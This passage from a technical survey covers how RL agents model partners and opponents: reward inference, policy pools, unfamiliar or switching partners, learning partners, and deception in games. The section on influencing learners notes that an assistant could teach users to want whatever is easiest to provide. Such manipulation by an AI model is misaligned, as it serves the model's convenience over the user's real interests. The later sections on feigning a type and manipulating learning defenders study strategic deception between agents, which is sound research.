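Their cooking experiment shows what can go wrong if the observer confuses altruism with self-interest. They replaced one of the slightly antisocial chefs with an AI partner that combined the inferred rewards with a chosen level of altruism. The table compares these partners with an ideal one that knows the true rewards. The first column is the difference between each partner's policy and the ideal partner's, and the second is the error in how well the remaining chef does, averaged over all levels of altruism. Lower is better in both.

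| Method | Policy error | Error in the chef's return |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, three pairs observed | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policies first, one pair observed | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Inverse Q-learning | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the observed behaviour | 0.188 | 0.548 |

Copying produced a policy closer to the ideal than two of the reward-based methods did, but it had the largest error in the chef's return. How well a method reproduced behaviour was therefore a poor guide to how helpful it was. Inferring a reward did not help when the inference was poor, as with inverse Q-learning, where making the AI partner more altruistic did not improve the chef's results and sometimes made them worse.

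### Partners with partly different goals

An ego agent may also have goals that its partner only partly shares. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies two games of this kind. In the first, two agents move around a grid. The corners give a reward only if both agents reach the same one, and each corner is worth 1 to some agents and 0 to others. The centre is worth only 0.2, but an agent can collect that reward alone.

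Once an agent reaches one of these cells, it has to stay there, so it should head for a corner it values if its partner is more than 20% likely to join it. It has to predict where its partner will go, but it doesn't need to know how much its partner values the corner.

In the second game, agents forage for three kinds of fruit, some of which take two agents to collect. In both games, the ego agent sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, first learns from recordings how agents pursue different goals. It then uses reinforcement learning to decide which goal the ego agent should pursue.

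GRILL earned more overall than a standard reinforcement learning agent and two agents that modelled their partners. When the agents in the first game had no goals in common, the standard agent chose the centre, the only cell worth going to, less than 30% of the time. In the foraging game, over 90% of the goals GRILL pursued were valuable to it and achievable. Its main weakness was that it sometimes collected fruit alone when it could have earned more by cooperating.

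A second version, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the partner's next action. In the foraging game, this helped most when the ego agent had little direct information about its partner's goals. It raised the average return by 5.5% when the signal of those goals was fairly clear, by 95.2% when it was very noisy, and by 142.6% when there was no signal. These percentages compare the two versions under the same conditions, so they don't show how much of the loss from a poor signal GRILL-M recovered. The ego agent also pursued its own reward, which it received throughout training, and didn't have to work out what would be good for its partner.

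### When behaviour is enough

The evidence indicates that predicting behaviour can be enough if the environment, the partners and the ego agent's purpose stay the same. It may not be enough if any of these changes, or if the ego agent has to serve the other agent's interests.

Estimating the reward explicitly is not always necessary or helpful for predicting behaviour in a new environment. ToMnet predicted where agents would go in new mazes without explicitly estimating their rewards, because it had been trained on many mazes. A reward inferred in one environment can also give worse predictions in another than assuming that the agent will behave as before, as in the corridor example.

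To apply Skalse and colleagues' test, a designer can look for different rewards that explain the observed behaviour and work out the best response to each. If the responses are the same, the designer doesn't need to know which reward is correct. If they differ, as they do for θ = (0.9, 0.05) and θ = (−0.05, −0.9), more observations of the same kind won't help, and it would be better to ask the user whether they want any fruit at all.

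## Agents unlike any seen in training

All four approaches begin with a set of possible partners. In reward estimation, the set is every noisily optimal agent with a reward of the assumed form. In a policy pool, it is the stored candidates, and in embeddings and meta-learning, it is roughly the training population. The real partner may be outside that set. It may also base its moves on something the model leaves out, such as the turn number. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable in that case.

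### How much a pool can cover

At a spacing of 0.25, a pool needs 81 candidates to cover the fruit grid's two reward parameters and about 3.5 billion to cover ten. Even with 3.5 billion candidates, the true θ can be up to 0.40 from the nearest one, compared with 0.18 for two parameters, because the small errors in each parameter add up.

Researchers' Overcooked pools often have 36 policies, enough to cover every combination of two values for each of five parameters. Counting combinations of parameter values also leaves out partners without a reward of the assumed form. In the fruit grid, an agent that always makes the same move in a given cell could be following any of 5²⁵ policies, or about 300 million billion.

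### Confidence in a wrong candidate

Suppose the other agent steps towards the first fruit 65% of the time. The pool holds two of the earlier candidates, A, which does so 80% of the time, and B, which does so 50% of the time. The average change per step in the log odds of B against A is

0.65 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.35 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.0152.

After 500 steps, the expected log odds are 7.6, or about 2,000 to 1 in favour of B. This is because B, although wrong like A, is slightly closer to the truth, with a KL divergence of 0.046 compared with 0.061 for A.

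Individual games vary a lot around this average. After 500 steps, the ego agent assigns a probability above 99% to B in about 59% of games and to A in about 21%. So in about four games out of five it is almost certain of a wrong candidate, and which one depends partly on chance.

The observations also make the ego agent's predictions worse. At the start, when A and B are equally likely, it predicts a step towards the first fruit with probability (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, which is correct. Later it usually predicts a probability close to 0.5 or 0.8.

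Reward estimation would work for this partner, since a difference of 0.62 between θ₁ and θ₂ produces the right behaviour. An embedding between those of A and B might also produce it.

### What the designer would notice

The script that walks round the edge of the grid is harder, because no θ produces it. If neither fruit is on its route, the estimator records no visits to either and lowers both values until they reach (−1, −1). This estimate is wrong, but a designer can read it as "dislikes both fruits" and ask the user whether that is true.

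If the pool doesn't include the script, the candidate that fits least badly will get the highest probability, often near 100%. The failure is obvious only if the candidates never act at random. In that case, once the other agent makes a move that every candidate rules out, all the probabilities are zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

An encoder may place the script's vector far from those of all the training agents, which the designer can check. But it can also place an unfamiliar agent among familiar ones. Even when an encoder recognises a new agent, as Grover and colleagues' did with new wrestlers, the agent's vector may not help much to predict results.

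Some systems are designed to represent their own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Opponent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Xu and colleagues distinguish randomness in the opponent's actions from the model's uncertainty about the opponent's policy. Their encoder feeds two decoders, one predicting exact moves and the other a distribution. The method outperformed earlier ones, especially against very random opponents. However, an edge-walking script isn't random at all, so this is not evidence that the method would identify one as unfamiliar.

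A meta-learned network can adapt wrongly to a new partner without any obvious sign. For example, a network might be trained on partners who step towards the first fruit either 80% or 20% of the time, then paired with one who does so 65% of the time. After 13 steps towards the first fruit and 7 towards the second, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favour of the 80% group, and a well-trained network will act as if the partner belongs to that group. If the network outputs only actions, the designer sees nothing unusual except perhaps a lower reward. Wang and colleagues, who built CooT, similarly criticise PACE because it matches each new partner to one from training and can fail when the partner's behaviour is new.

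None of these experiments tests all four approaches with the same unfamiliar partners, so there is no direct evidence about which fails least. Failures are easier to catch if the system assigns probabilities to the other agent's next action, because the designer can compare these probabilities with what the agent does. Reward estimation and pools always provide them. Embeddings and meta-learned beliefs do if the designer keeps a decoder, while a memory-based policy does not.

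### Testing whether every hypothesis is wrong

In the example with A and B, the designer need only count steps towards the first fruit. After 100 steps, the 65% partner has typically taken 65 in that direction. The expected count is 50 under B, with a standard deviation of 5, and 80 under A, with a standard deviation of 4. A count of 65 is at least three standard deviations from each, so the designer can reject both candidates long before step 500.

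Counting is not enough if the predicted probabilities change from turn to turn. Albrecht and colleagues developed a more general test, which

1. draws an artificial sequence of moves from the hypothesis, in the same situations the real agent faced;
2. scores how well the real and artificial moves fit the hypothesis;
3. draws more artificial sequences, usually 50, to learn how much such scores differ by chance;
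4. rejects the hypothesis if the real moves' score is too unusual, using a threshold of 1%.

They used three scores. The first compares the probability of each chosen action with that of the most likely action. The second measures how typical the chosen action's probability is, and the third compares how often each action was taken with its average predicted probability. Candidate B shows why it helps to combine them. B gives both steps the same probability, so the first two scores are the same whatever the other agent does. The third would be close to 1 if B were correct, but with the 65% partner it is about 0.85.

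In one experiment, the agents' action probabilities varied randomly from turn to turn. Over 1,000 games of 10,000 steps, most combinations of scores almost always led to the correct decision. The third score failed when used alone because different agents' average action frequencies became the same.

The test was less reliable with agents that adapted to the other player. It usually kept correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. A wrong hypothesis may predict the wrong behaviour only in situations that never come up, such as a betrayal. Accuracy improved when the other player acted randomly, which created more varied situations, but an assistant that acted randomly would annoy its user.

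### Falling back on a cautious policy

If the test keeps rejecting the hypotheses, Albrecht and colleagues suggest trying new ones or switching to a default such as the *maximin* policy, which has the best guaranteed result against any opponent.

The GSCU method, short for "greedy when sure and conservative when uncertain", uses a bandit algorithm to choose between a response to the opponent it has inferred and a fixed conservative policy, based on the rewards each earns. An assistant that can't see its reward would need another way to choose, such as a hypothesis test.

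Caution makes most sense in games like poker, where a good defensive strategy limits losses against any opponent. When the ego agent is meant to help the other agent, the guarantee may be worth very little. In the simple fruit example, the best guaranteed return is zero, which the ego agent can get by doing nothing.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with several baselines, one of which trains an agent against partners that try to minimise the team's score. That agent did better than every other method in an Overcooked kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone. It was the worst of the baselines in a foraging game and in a kitchen where the cooks depend on each other.

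### When wrong types are good enough

An ego agent can sometimes succeed without a correct hypothesis about the other agent. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the other agent alternates left, right, left, right, and the ego agent's task is to match the other agent's move once. The ego agent considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong, but both predict "right" on the second turn, so the ego agent succeeds by that turn. If its only hypothesis were right, left, right, left, it would choose the wrong move every time and never finish.

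Albrecht and colleagues prove that the ego agent will complete its task as reliably and quickly as if it knew the true types, provided that its beliefs lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities as that knowledge would. Software can check this condition, but only if the designer can specify the true types. The check is therefore useful for deciding whether a simplified pool is good enough for known partners, but much less useful for partners nobody has anticipated. For unanticipated partners, Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a type that learns the other agent's behaviour during play. As this type's predictions improve, Bayes' rule shifts belief towards it.

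Even a pool that contains the right types can produce wrong beliefs if the updating rule doesn't suit the agent. Suppose one type always plays X, another always plays Y, and the agent's type is redrawn at random every turn. Multiplying the probabilities that each type assigns to the observed actions soon eliminates both types, while adding them gives each type the correct probability of one half. But if the agent always plays X, and the alternative type plays X or Y at random, adding gives the true type a probability of only two thirds, however long the game lasts. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding works if, in the long run, the types stop acting randomly and stop choosing the same actions as one another.

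Their experiments on priors used 78 two-player games and pools of ten types that always included the true one. The prior had a lasting effect on payoffs even though the ego agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds. A prior favouring types against which the ego agent could earn a lot consistently produced higher payoffs than a uniform prior, while favouring a random half of the types had no consistent effect. A prior can therefore influence how the game is played as well as describe the likely partners, but these experiments don't show its effect when every type in the pool is wrong.

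### Training with hidden preferences

Another remedy is to make the training population more varied, so that fewer partners are unfamiliar. Many systems first train a pool of partners that all try to maximise the game's score, but these partners can end up behaving alike. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows this in an Overcooked kitchen where the tomatoes are far away and onion soup earns more, so every partner in such a pool cooked onions. An agent trained with them put onions into the pots that a partner that preferred tomatoes was filling, which ruined the soup.

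Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), has four steps:

1. Draw random weights for events such as delivering a soup, to give a partner a hidden reward like those of CooT's partners.
2. Train a partner to maximise that reward, alongside a second agent that maximises the game's score.
3. Keep the partners whose event counts differ most.
4. Train the ego agent with these partners and some ordinary ones.

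Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy, including an edge-walking script, can result from some hidden reward. In practice, the method covers only rewards built from the chosen events, and the result doesn't extend to partners who adapt.

The experiment compared HSP with three methods whose training partners all pursue the game's score. Every method used a pool of 36 policies. The ten test partners were hand-written scripts that differed from every policy in HSP's pool. HSP had the highest average score with eight of the ten test partners. The table shows results for six of the ten.

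| Partner's habit | Kitchen | Best of the other methods | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts tomatoes in pots | Distant Tomato | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Puts tomatoes in pots and delivers soup | Distant Tomato | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Puts tomatoes in pots | Many Orders | 282.6 | 317.8 |
| Leaves dishes on counters | Counter Circuit | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Leaves onions on counters | Coordination Ring | 124.0 | 121.2 |
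| Puts tomatoes in pots and delivers soup | Many Orders | 329.1 | 324.5 |

HSP's advantage was very large when the partner had a preference that the other pools had never included, and modest or absent otherwise. But the scripted partners' habits involved ingredients and dishes, which HSP's events also covered. The test therefore shows that HSP can handle new partners with the kinds of preference its designers expected.

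Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 people, divided among five kitchens. In Many Orders, teams with HSP averaged 383 points, compared with at most 324 for the other methods. In Distant Tomato, HSP was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot of tomatoes. When people preferred onions, it scored nearly as well as the best alternative (340 compared with 344). In two of the three simpler kitchens, all the methods did about equally well.

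A larger pool was not always better. When Yu and colleagues kept near-duplicate partners, the pool grew to 54 policies, but the ego agent did worse in two of three kitchens when paired with models of human players.

### Choosing partners that need different responses

If two partners have the same best response, the ego agent doesn't need to tell them apart. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) therefore look for the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner, and aim to have one training partner for each policy in the set.

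In one of their games, which shows why this is difficult, two agents each walk to a corner of a grid. They earn 10 if they meet at corner A or B, 8 if they meet at C or D, 6 if one is at A or B and the other is at C or D, and nothing otherwise. The smallest set has four policies, one for each corner.

Earlier methods rewarded each partner for doing well with its intended teammate and penalised it for doing well with the others' teammates. Let α be the weight of the penalty. Four partners that go to four different corners earn 36 with their intended teammates and 48 in the mismatched pairings, for a total of 36 − 48α. Two partners that go to A and two that go to B give 40 − 40α. The second total is higher for every α ≥ 0, so no such α makes this objective prefer partners for all four corners.

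Rahman and colleagues' method, L-BRDiv, instead requires every intended pairing to score higher than the corresponding mismatched ones by a small margin. The four different corners meet this requirement, because 10 and 8 are both more than 6, but duplicates don't. The algorithm increases the penalty for each pairing that violates the requirement and lowers it for the others.

L-BRDiv found all four corners, while the two earlier methods did not. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting the objects, it found five responses in three of its four runs and four responses in the other run. The resulting ego agents did significantly better with unseen, hand-written partners in three of four games. In the fourth game, where mismatched pairs earned nothing, the older methods worked about as well.

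These games are tiny, though, and the number of necessary responses can also grow very fast. If partners can collect three objects in any order, there are six orders, but with ten objects there are more than 3.6 million.

### Generating partners that expose weaknesses

ROTATE, by Wang and colleagues, creates partners in response to the ego agent's current weaknesses instead of fixing the population in advance. It trains a new partner to maximise the ego agent's *regret*, the best return any agent could get with that partner minus the return the ego agent gets. It then adds the partner to the population, trains the ego agent with the whole population, and repeats.

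Maximising the ego agent's regret can produce partners that sabotage it. For example, a robot cook might work well with its intended teammate but block the kitchen for the rest of the game if anyone else comes too close. The ego agent's regret is then high, but it learns little because it can do nothing once the kitchen is blocked.

ROTATE therefore measures regret from every state that the partner reaches, with either the ego agent or its best teammate. Once the robot has blocked the kitchen, even the best teammate would score zero, so the regret from that point is also zero. If V* is the return of the best possible teammate from a given state, the new partner maximises

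2 × average regret + λ₁ × average V* with the ego agent + λ₂ × average V* with the best teammate.

The second and third terms average V* over the states reached in each pairing, and reward the partner for remaining useful in those states. In a small game with a sabotage action, ROTATE's partners almost never chose to sabotage, while partners trained only on regret from the start of the game did so almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations.

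The main experiments used five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, with 9 to 13 unseen partners in each. ROTATE had the highest average return in five of the six tasks, all but the kitchen where the cooks can work alone. Another method, CoMeDi, did about as well in two of those five. ROTATE's training returns were higher with more cooperative training partners, but in one kitchen it did best with unseen partners after training with moderately cooperative ones.

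Unseen test partners can still resemble the training partners. Some of the test partners had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and a method that trains with similar partners did especially well with them. ROTATE also has to train a new partner and that partner's best teammate from scratch in every round, which takes a lot of computation.

### Measuring performance with unfamiliar partners

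Language models can negotiate a plan with a new partner in words, but they too can misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which two models have to find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each sees about half of the cells, and they must agree on every move. They are not told how to describe the maze. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone, both with the whole maze and with the two partial maps, and then paired each model with a copy of itself.

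Half of the models were almost perfect with the whole maze, but nearly all did significantly worse in pairs than alone. In one conversation, the first model gave each position as row then column, and the second read it as column then row. The start and goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so the mistake wasn't immediately obvious.

In pairs of different models, results depended heavily on which model spoke first. When a stronger model wrote the opening messages before a weaker one took over, much of the gap closed, probably because stronger models tended to define their coordinates at the start. The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date. The benchmark tests whether partners can establish a shared way of communicating, which is only part of adapting to a partner with unfamiliar habits or aims. For game-playing agents, the closest equivalent is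 the Overcooked benchmark of Jing and colleagues, where sequence models in new kitchens did worse than random play.

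## Agents that change, learn or conceal their aims

Most of the methods described so far assume that the other agent follows one fixed policy and doesn't act differently when observed. But an agent may change its mind partway through a game, may still be learning what it likes, or may know that it is being modelled and act accordingly. Concealment is the hardest of these cases because a good enough pretence may never show in the agent's behaviour, whereas a change of policy usually does eventually.

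### Switching from one policy to another

An ego agent that applies Bayes' rule over a fixed pool treats every move as evidence about a single unchanging policy. Suppose that for 50 steps the other agent follows candidate A, which steps towards the first fruit 80% of the time, and then changes to candidate C, which does so 20% of the time. Under A, each step adds 0.83 on average to the log odds of A against C, so after 50 steps the log odds are about 42, or a billion billion to 1. After the change, each step subtracts 0.83 on average. The ego agent therefore needs about 50 more steps to return to even odds, and for most of that time it is almost certain of the wrong policy.

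The remedy is to allow for a small chance of a switch at every step. If that chance is 1%, then after each update the ego agent replaces its belief with

new P(A) = 0.99 · P(A) + 0.01 · P(C).

Even complete certainty about A falls to 99%, so the odds before the next update can never exceed 99 to 1, or log odds of 4.6. C's typical behaviour reverses these odds in about six steps. But the ego agent is also easier to mislead by chance. Three steps in a row towards the second fruit now bring the odds back to about even, and an agent that is still following A does so 0.8% of the time.

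Error thresholds, as in the Switching Agent Model and the system of Mridul and colleagues, also avoid the build-up, but by letting old evidence fade. Reward estimation needs a similar mechanism, because an estimator that weighs all moves equally will give both fruits the same estimated value if the agent spent half its time pursuing each. A filter that updates its estimate at every step can follow the change. Encoders that average over an episode have the same problem as equal weighting, while MeLIBA's temporary variables can represent a change during a game. But a meta-learned network will learn to predict changes only if some of its training partners changed.

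### Bayesian policy reuse

An ego agent may not have time to learn a response from scratch whenever its partner changes. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015) give it a library of ready-made responses and a record of how well each one does in each known situation. At the start of every episode, the ego agent chooses the response most likely to beat the best average return it currently expects. It then receives a signal σ and updates its belief over the situations k:

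P(k | σ) is proportional to P(σ | k, response used) · P(k).

The signal can be anything that correlates with performance. In one example, a robot golfer with four clubs faces a hole 179 yards away and gets only a rough measure of how far each shot missed. Its first shot goes 35 yards too far. The robot has never played a hole of this length, but the miss fits its records for a 170-yard hole, so it picks the right club for the second shot.

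A larger test involved a wildlife reserve with 68 places where poachers might be. Most versions of the method settled on an answer after about 15 drone flights, whereas trying every response in turn would take 68. In a simulated telephone bank with 20 speech models, the system adapted fastest when it saw each step of the caller's reaction and slowest when it saw only the final score. For an assistant that receives no reward, the user's moves may therefore be a better signal than the reward would have been.

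Rosman and colleagues assumed that the situation stays the same. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adapts their method to opponents that switch strategies. The adapted version, BPR+, keeps the probability of every known strategy above zero. If recent rewards are improbable under all the known strategies, it starts learning a new one.

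One test of BPR+ used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. When an opponent switched from tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, to always defecting, BPR+ detected the change within three rounds, while an earlier method took more than 30.

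The opposite change, from constant defection to tit-for-tat, is much harder to notice. The best response to constant defection is to defect, and tit-for-tat also answers defection with defection, so the agent sees no difference when the opponent switches. BPR+ therefore occasionally tries another action to see whether the opponent responds differently, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call *drift exploration*. This raised the average reward against this opponent from 0.99 to 1.67, while an agent told about the switch would get 2. Against the other switching opponents, it lowered the reward by at most 0.05 points per round. An assistant using this method would sometimes have to serve the user less well in order to test for a change.

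BPR+ can also extend its library. In one game it first faced constant defection at round 100 and had learned the best response by about round 160. When the same strategy returned at round 300, BPR+ needed only about three rounds to find the best response. But BPR+ can learn a new response only if the opponent doesn't switch again during the learning.

Rewards can also carry too little information to identify a partner's policy. Suppose a partner has six possible policies, each needing a different response, and any mismatch earns zero. A zero then rules out one policy and leaves the other five equally likely. In *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues also compare the partner's observed actions with a model of each known policy. Their system, deep BPR+, multiplies the usual update by a factor that is larger for policies with a smaller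 KL divergence from the observed behaviour. In two cooperative grid games and a small football game, it identified the partner's policy more accurately than BPR+, especially when the partner switched often. BPR+ was much less accurate in that case because the partner often switched again before BPR+ had ruled out the wrong policies.

Deep BPR+ also combines its stored responses in one network with shared early layers and starts from those layers when it learns a new response. This made learning faster and more reliable than starting from any single stored response.

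### Opponents that respond to the ego agent

An opponent may switch because it is modelling the ego agent. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, consider an opponent that itself uses Bayesian policy reuse. Their method, Bayes-ToMoP, holds two beliefs, one about the opponent's strategy and one about what the opponent expects the ego agent to do. From the second belief it works out the opponent's best choice, ĵ. It then combines this prediction with the first belief, using a confidence c between 0 and 1:

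combined P(j) = (1 − c) · P(j), plus c if j = ĵ.

The confidence rises while the ego agent's results improve and falls when they get worse, so the method reverts to its ordinary belief if the opponent is not reasoning about the ego agent.

The table shows win rates in a football game on a seven-by-seven grid. The opponent either used Bayesian policy reuse, switched at random between fixed strategies, or alternated between these two. DRON is He and colleagues' network, which learns a hidden vector for each opponent.

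| Method | Reasoning opponent | Randomly switching opponent | Alternating opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| DRON | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Plain policy reuse won half its games against the reasoning opponent because that opponent was a copy of it. Bayes-ToMoP won almost every game because it reasoned exactly one level deeper, but it lost this advantage when it played against itself. Yang and colleagues prove that Bayes-ToMoP will eventually identify any strategy in its library with certainty, but the proof assumes that the strategy is fixed.

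### When the other agent is still learning

A learner's early choices show what it expects to like, which may differ from what it actually likes. Suppose a partner would choose the second fruit 70% of the time if it knew both fruits well, so that θ₁ − θ₂ = −0.85. At first it wrongly expects to prefer the first fruit by the same amount, and it needs 100 choices to find out. After 200 choices it has picked each fruit about 100 times, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ₁ − θ₂ is 0. More data slowly dilutes the early mistakes, and the estimate reaches −0.66 after 1,000 choices and −0.83 after 10,000.

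A method that looks for switches would adapt sooner, but it would wrongly infer that the partner used to prefer the first fruit. A good helper would have brought the second fruit from the start.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first general analysis of this problem for decisions that extend over many states. A learner acts and sees its own rewards, while a predictor sees only the states and actions and has to estimate the reward at every step. How well the predictor can do this depends on what it may assume about the learner.

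A *no-regret* learner may explore in any way, as long as its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero. For example, its total loss after T steps might be at most √T, which is 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. For such a learner, a predictor can find good actions simply by assuming that whatever the learner last did in the same state is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these predictions loses at most the learner's own total loss plus one point per state.

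But no predictor can recover the rest of a no-regret learner's reward. An agent that always picks the first of two fruits has no regret whether it loves that fruit and dislikes the second or likes both equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, because of such cases, any predictor's error can stay equally large at every step.

The second kind of learner is noisily optimal for its current estimate of the reward, and that estimate converges to the truth. Its occasional second choices show how much it values the alternatives. The predictor can then use

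estimated reward of action a = (1/η) · log(share of choices that were a) + constant,

where η is the learner's reliability, which the predictor must know. This is the calculation that gave −0.66 and −0.83 for the partner above. If the learner's total error grows no faster than √T, the predictor's average error also shrinks to zero, at roughly the rate 1/√T. The guarantee is weak when the learner hardly ever takes some of the actions, because the logarithm of a tiny share is very sensitive to chance.

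These results are purely theoretical and leave some questions open, such as how closely a predictor can match this learner's action probabilities. The second model also assumes that people eventually work out exactly what each option is worth to them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the limits of human reasoning. Still, the results justify some optimism about an assistant whose user is new to a task, provided the user keeps trying alternatives.

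### Influencing what the other agent learns

If the other agent learns from its experience, the ego agent's actions affect the policy that the other agent learns. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, include this effect in the definition of the game. In addition to the transition function for states, each agent has an update function, which gives the probability of its next policy given its current policy and latest experience. The ego agent then plans over changes in both states and policies.

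Their method, FURTHER, doesn't need to see the other agent's policy or its learning rule. An encoder maintains an estimated policy embedding for the other agent and updates it after every step, while a decoder checks the embedding against that agent's actions. As in MeLIBA, training discourages abrupt changes in the estimate. The ego agent's policy takes the embedding as an input and maximises the long-run average reward per step,

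(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T, as T grows without limit.

In one test, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Both want to go together, but the ego agent prefers Bach, and its partner has initially learned to choose Stravinsky. The ego agent can give in, or keep choosing Bach and earn nothing until the partner learns to follow. Suppose the ego agent earns 1 per step when both choose Stravinsky and 2 when both choose Bach. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding out is worthwhile only if the partner switches within 68 steps. If the ego agent instead maximises its long-run average reward, any finite wait is worthwhile.

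FURTHER consistently got its partner to choose Bach, while a similar method with discounted rewards often settled for Stravinsky. In simulated sumo wrestling, FURTHER won 60.6% of its matches against that method and 63.9% against one that ignored the opponent's learning. This is good evidence that modelling the learning process helps a selfish agent. In an assistant, the same skill could be harmful, because the assistant could teach users to want whatever is easiest to provide.

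A network can also learn to anticipate other learners without an explicit model of how they update. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models to play 100-round games of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple random strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

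The learning agents ended up cooperating. They defected if the researchers told them who their opponent was at the start of each game, or if the agents trained only with other learners. Cooperation therefore seems to require agents having to infer their opponent's identity from its moves. The second comparison is less clear, because it also removed the initial training on games between simple strategies.

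Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three stages, and tested each:

1. Varied opponents teach an agent to identify its opponent during the game and move towards the best response.
2. This makes the agent vulnerable to *extortion*. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to respond in ways that made cooperation the first agent's best option while keeping the larger share of the points for itself.
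3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each put pressure on the other to cooperate. They became more cooperative within games, and further training reinforced the change.

The explanation is plausible because the experiments show that each stage can happen, although in the mixed population all the stages would happen at once. The agents were also small and played only one game. The second stage matters more widely because an agent that adapts to its opponent gives that opponent a way to control it.

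### Feigning a type

An opponent that knows how the ego agent updates its belief can choose moves for their effect on that belief. The earlier bold response is worth +10 against type A and −10 against type B, while the cautious response is worth 4 against either. If the ego agent starts with even odds, two steps towards the first fruit raise A's probability to 72%. The bold response is then worth 4.4, so the ego agent plays it. An opponent of type B can take those two steps deliberately to induce the bold response and benefit from it.

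The designer could add a third type, "B pretending to be A". But this type acts exactly like A until the pretence ends, so the ego agent can't tell the two apart before then. If, under the prior, one in three agents that behave like A is pretending, the bold response is worth only 3.3 on average, and the ego agent should stay cautious however long it has watched.

The same problem affects the other approaches. Reward estimation will recover the reward the opponent is imitating, and an encoder will place the opponent among the agents it resembles. A meta-learned network may learn to detect deception if its training population included deceivers, but only if deceivers behave somewhat differently from the agents they imitate.

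Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, work out how much an attacker can gain by pretending to have different values in security games, which have helped to schedule patrols at Los Angeles Airport. The defender commits to a random pattern of protection, which the attacker observes before choosing a target. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker values, it can try different patterns and learn from the responses.

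In their example, one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 from each successful attack, while the attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B. A defender who knows this guards A 75% of the time and B 25%. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target and, by the usual convention for ties, attacks A, so the defender expects to lose 0.25. Suppose instead that the attacker always behaves as though A were worth only 1. The defender learns to divide the guard's time equally. The attacker's expected gain from attacking A doubles to 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5.

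Gan and colleagues prove that, in these games, an attacker can always do as well as possible by misleading the defender into playing the defender's own maximin strategy, which has the best guaranteed result. The defender could have calculated that strategy without learning anything about the attacker. The defender also can't detect the deception, because the attacker never drops the pretence.

The defender can still make lying less profitable by changing how it uses what it learns. Suppose it announces that it will always guard B slightly less than its estimate recommends, for example 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who claims to value both targets equally must then attack B to be consistent with that claim. It gains only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best such rule when the possible attacker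 types are known, and a heuristic for when they aren't.

Manipulation can also occur outside security games. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in any game where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, the second player can always compute false preferences that are optimal or nearly so. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) points out that posing as a pure enemy is not always the best lie. It also describes work in which a patient learner gets honest responses from a less patient opponent. A lie lowers the opponent's reward now and raises it later, so an opponent that discounts the future heavily has less reason to lie. Agents that want exactly the same thing have no reason to lie to each other, so this problem is less serious for assistants than for poker programs.

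Some deceivers reason more deeply than their victims can. An agent that models others as simple reward-seekers doesn't consider that someone might be manipulating its beliefs. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, give such an agent a separate test of whether the other's behaviour matches its expectations. If the behaviour doesn't match, the agent stops using its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing further deals even when this lowers its own reward. The threat of this response makes deception less attractive, even if the agent doesn't understand how it is being deceived.

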